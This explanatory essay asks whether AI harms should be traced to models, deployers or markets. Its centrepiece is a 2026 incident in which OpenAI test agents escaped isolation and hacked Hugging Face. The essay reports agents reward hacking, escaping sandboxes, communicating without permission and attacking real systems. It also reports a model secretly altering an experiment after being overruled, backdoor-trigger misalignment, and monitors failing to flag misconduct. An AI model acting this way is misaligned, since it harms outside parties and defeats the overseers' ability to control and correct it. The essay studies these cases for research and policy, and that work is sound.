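# Attributing AI harms to models, deployers or markets, and why the choice matters

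## The question and the parties it concerns

When an AI system does harm, some people attribute the harm to the model, the trained network at the centre of the system. Others attribute it to the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use and decided what it could do and how closely to monitor it. Still others attribute it to the market, meaning the competition and business incentives under which companies build and use AI. The choice matters beyond the single case. A court that traces a harm to a defective model will make the company that trained it pay, while a legislature that blames careless use will impose duties on the hospitals and banks that buy AI systems. Anyone who blames competition between companies has little reason to expect a better-behaved model to end the harm.

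### One break-in, three explanations

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. These agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. They got out without any person telling them to.

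Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. According to OpenAI's technical account, the agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

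OpenAI published its explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It describes four patterns of misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to pursue what its developers, its users or society intend. First, the agents cheated by seeking a passing score in ways the test's designers had not meant to allow, which researchers call reward hacking. Second, they rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Third, they communicated without permission. Fourth, they took on each other's goals: one agent that had balked at attacking an outside company went ahead after another posted a signal to go. OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In a training run that had contributed to the main model,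 it found that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure had become more frequent, and that the training process had rewarded such behaviour.

The same document lists things that people did or did not do. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI already had automated monitors reading the models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it did not use them on these tests. By its own estimate, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. There were earlier signs too. An internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and after an alert on 27 June, on-call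 staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, had reached much the same verdict in July on far less evidence. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* he called OpenAI "completely reckless" for lowering the guardrails, running the models in badly isolated environments and monitoring them too loosely to shut them down. The August findings support him on the guardrails and the monitoring. OpenAI disagrees about the isolation, since it had tested the environment and the agents got through using previously unknown flaws. That defence is weaker because the company had discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of part of the same infrastructure.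 It made repairs and restarted the tests two days later.

In the same article, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected that saying a model "went rogue" moves the blame from the company that ran the experiment to the model. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* repeated the objection after the August reports. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* disagreed, arguing that people who play the episode down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, took neither side. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, he rejected the science-fiction sense of "rogue" but found the model's conduct the interesting part, because it had treated the internet as one more obstacle.

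The commentators mostly agree that the agents did something no one had asked them to do, and that OpenAI had left off protections that would have made it less likely. They disagree about which of these facts needs explaining. Someone who expects a capable model to try anything that might raise its score will be surprised that nobody was watching, whereas the agents' behavior will surprise someone who expects a model to do only its assigned task.

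In a third account, published in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the New York University professor Justin Cappos attributed the episode partly to the way models pursue goals and partly to competition, which gives a company little incentive to impose safety controls on itself alone. The evidence for the role of competition is thin, mostly because no one has looked for it. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, and none concerned deadlines, budgets or rivals. (The agreement also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the safeguards had worked, so the public has only OpenAI's word on both.) There is one indirect sign of the pressure Cappos describes, since a company that delays its research when its rivals do not risks falling behind them. OpenAI says that its response delayed its frontier research at significant cost, and in late August its largest planned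 training run was still on hold.

### The chain of parties

Several parties usually play a part between the making of a model and an injury. Someone supplies data, and a developer trains a model on it. An integrator builds the model into a product by adding instructions, tools, safeguards and an interface, which together with the model make up an AI system. A deployer puts the system to use, and a user tells it what to do in a particular case. The person harmed may be the user or someone who never used the system. Some of these roles have other names in legislation. In EU law, a company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name is a "provider", and in some US bills the deployer is an "operator".

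The table sets an ordinary case, a clinic that uses AI to write up consultations, beside the events of July 2026.

| Party | In the clinic | In the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | A firm that sells recordings of medical conversations | Among others, the researchers who wrote the test tasks |
| Developer | The laboratory that trains the speech model | OpenAI |
| Integrator | A software firm that builds a note-taking tool on the model | OpenAI, which connected the models to a test environment that included other firms' software |
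| Deployer | The clinic | OpenAI |
| User | The doctor | The OpenAI staff who ran the tests |
| Person harmed | A patient whose notes give the wrong dose | Hugging Face, and people whose accounts the agents used |

In the clinic's case, no single party fully knows both the model and the patients. The laboratory that trained the model has never met the patients, and the clinic that treats them cannot inspect the model. If the notes give a wrong dose, each can blame another party, and each may be partly right.

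In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held four of the six roles. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that has sued over the break-in, argues that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). When one company holds these roles, firms don't have their usual argument over which of them should pay. People can still disagree about which role explains the harm, because the roles remain separate inside the company. Training a model, running a test and answering a security alert are different jobs, and information can get lost between them, much as it does between a laboratory and a clinic. OpenAI found that the leaders who handled the 5 July alarm did not understand the significance of the message board that another team had discovered in May.

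Even so, the test tasks came from outside. The task writers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Few people would hold the task writers responsible for a break-in at another company, but a full list of causes would include them, so it matters whether one is listing causes or responsible parties.

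### Four things that attribution can mean

Attributing a harm can mean identifying its cause, holding someone morally responsible, assigning legal liability, or choosing where to intervene to prevent a recurrence. Each can point to a different party. Suppose a housing association uses an AI system to sort repair requests by urgency. A tenant writes in Polish that she can smell gas. The model, which was trained almost entirely on English messages, ranks her request as routine, and two days later an explosion injures her. The most immediate cause is the model's misreading of her message. A manager may be morally responsible for removing the clerk who used to check the queue, despite knowing that many tenants wrote in other languages. The association may be legally liable as landlord, whatever the manager knew. The best place to intervene may be the software firm that sold the system, because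 it could protect the tenants of all its customers by adding one rule that sends every message in an unfamiliar language to a human reader.

Those answers can all be correct at once. People who appear to disagree about an AI harm are sometimes answering different questions, and a good deal of the Hugging Face dispute is like this.

Naming a cause requires evidence of what happened and of what would have happened if one thing had been different. Investigators need records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sets out what developers and deployers should keep and hand over on request. Investigators may also need to run the model. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand transcripts but could not run the main model, so they could not change one condition and see whether the behaviour went away. METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by the leading companies' agents, including escapes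 from testing, invented results and actions that users had not wanted. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Moral responsibility depends on what particular people knew and could control. For the July break-in, those people include the staff who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Did they understand what they were seeing, and could they reasonably have been expected to? A finding that training made the model prone to cheat does not settle either question. Hutchins's charge of recklessness is moral, while OpenAI's four patterns are a causal explanation, so one could accept both in full.

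Liability has its own rules and can exist without blame. LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. It seeks an injunction but no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. LASST relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from pleading that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Knowledge will probably be the hardest thing to prove. Hutchins said in July that hacking law requires someone to hack knowingly, and Mishcon de Reya's legal analysis, *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), is subtitled "Harm Without Malicious Intent". LASST argues that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either with actual knowledge or in wilful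 blindness, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST would still have to prove this even though OpenAI cannot plead autonomy.

The best place to intervene to prevent future harm need not be the main cause of past harm. OpenAI put the models' behaviour first in its explanation and is changing how it trains them, but many of its other remedies concern the conditions of use. It now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tool-using training runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A bill from two members of Congress would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems, a control that also does not depend on knowing why a model misbehaved.

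### Accidents, misuse and structure

A common way of sorting AI risks comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019). Accident risks arise when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse risks arise when people use AI for harmful ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, which covers how AI changes the environment in which people act and how that environment shapes the way people build and use AI. They argued that talk of accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step before the harm, when the chain of causes is often much longer. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Engineers had disabled its emergency braking because they worried that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, so competitive pressure contributed to what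 looks like a technical failure.

These headings fit the model, deployer and market views only loosely. "Accident" comes close to the model view, but it also covers a sound model that someone has connected badly. "Misuse" covers only a small part of the deployer view, because the deployer in most disputes, like the clinic, wanted a useful result and supervised the system poorly. "Structure" is broader than the market view because it includes rivalry between states and the effect of AI on the military balance, where business incentives may play no part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were also sorting risks so that policymakers would not overlook a whole class of them, whereas the three views compete to explain the same event.

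David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objects to the older pair of terms in a 2023 essay, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future). He argues that they hide negligence. "Misuse" suggests that someone meant harm, and "accident" suggests that no one is to blame. A developer who knows that a system may be dangerous and goes ahead anyway fits neither description.

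The Hugging Face incident falls into that gap. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, so it was not misuse, and most people choosing between the two labels would call it an accident. That label would not lead them to ask about the alert of 27 June or the decision to restart the tests. A safety engineer might reply that "accident" has never implied innocence, since inquiries into air crashes often find bad management behind them. But this does not remove Krueger's worry that sorting harms into accidents and misuse directs attention towards better engineering and keeping AI from bad actors, and away from whether a company took reasonable care.

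## The view that harm comes from properties of the model

Someone who holds the model view can agree with Krueger that a company was careless and still think that carelessness doesn't explain the main thing, which is why the model acted as it did. A badly isolated test environment only gives a model the opportunity to attack a stranger's computers. On this view, the model takes that opportunity because of a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, which training gave it without anybody choosing it.

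Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved towards this explanation of its own incidents during 2026. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it also blamed two faults in the models. These were recklessness in pursuit of a task and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented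 the incidents, but it also examined the models' behaviour because isolation sometimes fails and "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

The case for concentrating on the model, and not on each place where someone uses it, rests on how companies distribute AI. One trained network sits inside many products. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, are a single model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A disposition in that network is present in both products and in every tool that customers build on them, even where a safeguard keeps it from showing. A clinic or a bank that rents the model over the internet cannot examine the network or retrain it. The developer can do both, and its correction reaches every customer who moves to the new version. (Models whose makers publish the network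 itself are an exception, since anyone can retrain those and nobody can recall the copies.)

### How training produces a disposition nobody chose

Reward hacking, the cheating for a score that OpenAI found in its agents, arises in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores the results. Each task has an environment made up of files, tools and the grader.

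Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and the grader checks only whether a set of tests passes. The model makes 16 attempts. Fifteen are honest, fail and score 0. In the remaining attempt, although no one has told it to cheat, the model rewrites the tests so that any program will pass, and scores 1. A common training method compares each attempt's score with the group's average, here 1/16. The cheating attempt is 15/16 above the average and each honest attempt is 1/16 below it, so training makes the cheat more likely and the honest approaches slightly less likely.

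If a few honest attempts had succeeded, training would have strengthened honest repair along with the cheat. When no honest attempt can solve a task, only cheating can earn a reward, so laboratories worry about impossible tasks as well as graders that accept cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls environments with either defect "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior".

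A single episode like this changes little, but a training run includes many environments, and the cheats that earn reward vary between them. All of them involve working out what the grader checks and supplying it, and a model may carry that general habit into situations where there is no grader. Anthropic saw something like this in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add many disclaimers to get a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

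Faulty environments are hard to find because there are so many environments to check. In April Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems including broken tasks and reward hacking. Its automated monitors had already detected some of the faulty ones, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

### From narrow training to broad misconduct

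A tendency to cheat at coding exercises matters much more if it spreads to other behaviour. The best-known evidence that such tendencies spread comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave essentially none. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

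In one variation, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and training on the same code produced almost no broad misconduct. Since the code had not changed, the model in the main experiment had apparently generalised from something about the assistant's conduct towards the user. In another variation, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

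Follow-up work supports the claim that developers can find and repair such faults. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identified a pattern of activity inside the network that accompanied the misconduct, and found that retraining on a few hundred good examples largely removed the misconduct. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) connected the effect to reward hacking: a model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's real coding environments also sabotaged safety research code in 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared, much as it had with the security class.

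In August 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise on a larger scale, training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this version broke out of its sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent), tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before that training, the model did nothing as severe. Anthropic also built a simplified replica of the Hugging Face attack. The cheating-trained version carried it out in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

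These experiments change the training but keep the test the same, so the resulting change in behaviour is good evidence that training can cause misconduct of this kind. They are weaker evidence about any particular incident, because Anthropic had selected and concentrated the faulty environments, whereas a normal training run dilutes them among sound ones. When Anthropic searched for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found mild forms in 2 to 3 per cent of training episodes, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it could not identify a root cause. The fault had also become rarer in later models before anyone was tracking it, so a developer could presumably introduce such a fault without noticing too.

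### Different models in the same setting

If harm comes from properties of the model, replacing only the model should change how often harm occurs. Anthropic's tests of November 2026 fit that prediction. When the sandbox was deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

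The size of such a gap depends on what testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in a leaky sandbox, with something useful just outside it. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but the rate at which they went on to behave in misaligned ways had fallen sharply.

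Anthropic's two replications of its own incidents compare more models. In one, the model gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. In the other, it gets an ordinary technical job that it cannot finish without probing the edge of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
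| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models differ, but they do not fall into one order from safe to dangerous. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst at staying in its sandbox but unremarkable in the hacking exercise. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. A buyer comparing the models' safety would therefore need to specify the intended use. The setting also varied somewhat, because an AI auditor played out each scenario and adapted it to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic is wary of using the results to rank models closely.

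For a stricter comparison, Anthropic replayed the records of the real incidents, stopping each just before a harmful step and letting different models take the next turn. On the Mythos 5 record, Mythos 5 held back about 23 per cent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent and Opus 5 every time. Since everything before that turn was identical, the difference must come from the model. Yet on the record of an unreleased research model, Opus 5 almost never held back. How a model behaves for one turn in the middle of another model's work may also be a poor guide to what it would do from the start.

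The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally compared how models behave on the live internet. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards off. In 10 runs, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which leaves one of the other models' 79 runs. The numbers are small, but nobody had designed the challenge to provoke this behaviour.

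Models from different companies also behave differently. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models into a fictional AI laboratory where a project leader had overruled the agent's objections to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in one of 20, and the other ten models did so in none of their combined 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models. They had refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the absence of covert changes by another model may only mean that nobody has yet found a version of the scenario that leads it to make them.

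### Whether a test predicts behaviour in use

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests, but a disposition matters because of what the model will do in use. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

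Testers can add a scenario once they have thought of it, but a model that recognises tests is harder to deal with. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If the model behaved well because it suspected a test, the 3.1 per cent figure could make it look much better behaved than it is. Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Pogorelec reports.

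The 96 per cent figure is less damning than it looks, though. A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and in these cases the suspicion was correct. Tests mislead when a model suspects it is being tested during tests but not during real use. A model that raised the possibility in both settings might behave the same way in each.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's hacking replication, every severely harmful run involved a model that had described its situation as fake in some way, so recognising the test probably raised the measured rate. But Mythos 5 gave the same justification on the real internet, where it was false. A model that takes fewer precautions whenever it thinks its surroundings are simulated will do real damage when it is wrong.

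Anthropic calls building tests that represent real use an open research problem, but says it can study a model's dispositions in ways other than staged tests. One is to edit the record of a real incident and see what changes the outcome. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed that record, the model engaged with the company's site about 69 per cent of the time. Adding proof that the company was real lowered the figure only to 67 per cent, while a banner forbidding access lowered it to 23 per cent and an explicit prohibition in the instructions lowered it to zero. The fault therefore lay mainly in how the model judged permission. Counting bad outcomes alone would not have shown this.

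Anthropic also examines activity inside the network, which weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. It searches past records too, and a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further incidents as serious as the four it knew about. But these searches often rely on another model to read the records, which is a weakness. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, which referred to simulation, but about half when the reasoning was removed.

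These methods work best on failures that someone already suspects. The fall from 39 to about 3 per cent is strong evidence that the models differ, but much weaker evidence of how safe the newer ones are in use.

### What the view asks of developers

If harm comes from a disposition that only the developer can reach, the main duties should fall on the developer, mostly before release. Some of these duties concern training. Since its freeze in April, Anthropic has required staff to re-certify every repaired environment before using it in another training run. Other duties concern testing, preferably by outsiders. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that covered the model's ability to do AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Outside testers cannot begin without the developer's consent.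 Before AISI tested Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had kept an earlier new model out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

On this view, developers also need release thresholds, which are levels of capability or misbehaviour at which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

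A threshold restrains a company only if everyone can tell when a model has crossed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the safety documents that accompany new models, doubts anyone can. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes Anthropic's marginal decisions as "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers data, the numbers go up, and it then decides whether they have gone up enough. He thinks most of these decisions turn out well, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low, but he objects to Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy.

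Better tests would still leave some need for judgement. A developer cannot turn a failure rate of 3 per cent in tempting scenarios into an estimate of harm without knowing how often customers put the model in such scenarios, with what permissions and under whose supervision. Much of this depends on choices deployers make after the developer releases the model. Anthropic, for example, says it does not know how often the conditions in its hacking replication arise in use.

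## The view that harm comes from the deployer's choices

Developers rarely know the conditions in which their customers will use a model. People who hold the deployer view treat this as the central fact about AI safety. On their account, the same model can be harmless in one organisation and dangerous in another, depending on what each organisation lets it do.

### The phishing argument

The best-known case against the model view is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

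Suppose a model writes a short email for a criminal, telling an employee that a project deadline has moved to tonight and that she should follow a link to confirm her part. Nothing in the text is malicious, and a real project manager might send the same words. The harm comes from the linked web page, which copies her password and which the criminal never shows the model. Any rule that makes the model refuse the criminal would also make it refuse a manager who made the same request, so a developer could be certain that the model never wrote a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails.

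Better training doesn't help here, because good judgement can't supply the fact the model is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its own rules. Developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but the phishing criminal doesn't need the model to break any rule. Disinformation is similar. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add misleading context to the summaries.

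In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving a model more context through access to a user's personal information. They accept that the model could then judge intentions better, but argue that this access would violate the security principle of least privilege and create new opportunities to steal the data. Under least privilege, each part of a system should have only the access its task requires.

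Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and they think developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. At first they also listed intimate images made without consent, but they withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person depicted has agreed. Many developers block all nudes anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is worthwhile because users lose much less than they would from a ban on writing email. They also exclude overreliance on flawed models for legal and medical advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. The clinic whose note-taking tool records the wrong dose probably falls outside their argument for the same reason.

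### Where the defences should go

Their first recommendation is to put the main defences against misuse outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses have been improving for two decades, and they work on phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. The second is to judge a model by the risk it adds to what other models and tools already make possible. By that measure, they found that openly released models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but a substantial risk of non-consensual intimate images. The software finding describes the models of 2024, and OpenAI's agents have since escaped a test environment through previously unknown flaws.

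The other two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what it can be made to do. Narayanan and Kapoor think any model can be misused, so red teams should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do instead of testing whether misuse is possible. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer that built the best hacking tool it could, and found that it worked, would have no way to fix the model and would have to admit to releasing it knowingly. OpenAI's tests of July 2026 are a partial counterexample, because the company was trying to measure its own models' full hacking ability. Those tests were also a deployment, since OpenAI chose the task, permissions and supervision.

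The essay supports the deployer view less directly than its title suggests. In the phishing case the deployer is the criminal, who has no interest in preventing the harm. Prevention falls to the victim's employer and email provider, neither of which chose to use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences place a great burden on everyone else. People must now learn, for instance, that a realistic video may prove nothing. They hold that developers should morally bear some of the social burden of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, although they see no legal tool to enforce this. Developers therefore keep some responsibility even when the defences lie outside the model. If anything, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that developers would get off too lightly under the model view, because a company could certify its model as safe and accept liability only when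 that guarantee failed.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought Narayanan and Kapoor had made some important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the system or the context of deployment. He thought choosing between them takes skill that a blanket rule can't replace.

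The phishing argument is about whether a model has enough information to tell good uses from bad. O'Keefe asks a slightly different question, whether changing the model is worthwhile. The block on nudes shows that it can be, even when the model can't tell the difference. So he is right that the title claims too much, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this when they write that aligning models is not useless. But his reply doesn't refute the phishing argument. When harmful and harmless requests look identical, and the harmless ones are common and valuable, no change to the model will separate them. How much AI harm takes this form is an empirical question that a few examples can't settle.

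### Agents that nobody told to do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse. They thought their argument also applied to many accidents and cases of reward hacking, "though less strongly", and the Hugging Face incident gives a reason for the qualification. No criminal was hiding anything from those agents. In *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) writes that they worked much as an experienced attacker would. An agent that carries out a whole attack has access to the parts that a phishing criminal would hide from a model. The agent that balked at attacking an outside company evidently knew the relevant fact, but in Anthropic's replay, proof that the target was real barely deterred Claude Opus 4.7.

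The same replay also gives the deployer view some support, because an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced the attacks to zero. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can evidently prevent some harms that originate in its training. For agents, then, the view can rest on what the people around the model control, including the systems it can reach and whether anyone is watching, but not on what the model doesn't know.

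In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the primary defence against misalignment "lies downstream", in measures such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity. They give deployers and developers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and they approve of regulators who focus more on how AI is used than on how it is developed. They also expect organisations to try a system on less important work before trusting it with more important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips broke traffic laws to get there faster, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

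OpenAI's quick restart of its tests in July fits poorly with that last prediction. Its plan to prevent a recurrence fits the deployer view better. Of the four parts OpenAI lists (containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response), only alignment mainly involves changing the model.

People also disagree about whether such measures would be enough without alignment. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they would not. Much depends on how capable the models become, because containment works only while a model can't find weaknesses that its builders missed. Outsiders have an even harder task. Komaitis observes that an internet service can check who is connecting to it but can't easily determine whether an agent is acting within the authority its operator gave it.

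### Safety in a context of use

Safety engineers reached a similar position long before there were language models. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast their discipline's methods with those of AI developers. Downstream safety, their term for the engineering approach, starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. Engineers work back from the hazard to the faults that could cause it, then add controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. They then make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for one application in one defined environment. In upstream safety, developers of general-purpose models measure what a model can do, such as assist a cyberattack, and refine the model before anyone knows exactly where it will be used.

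McDermid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Each control would do little to reduce the main risk in the other setting.

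Carmakers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will go, calling it a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, or the rear axle and each front wheel, or the rear wheels alone. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

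Context also affects what counts as a good test result. Engineers of safety-critical systems may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while tests of language models have found jailbreak success rates in the tens of per cent. McDermid and colleagues say this looks very far from acceptable, but add that what is acceptable depends on the use. A model that fails against one jailbreak in five could still be adequate for suggesting recipes.

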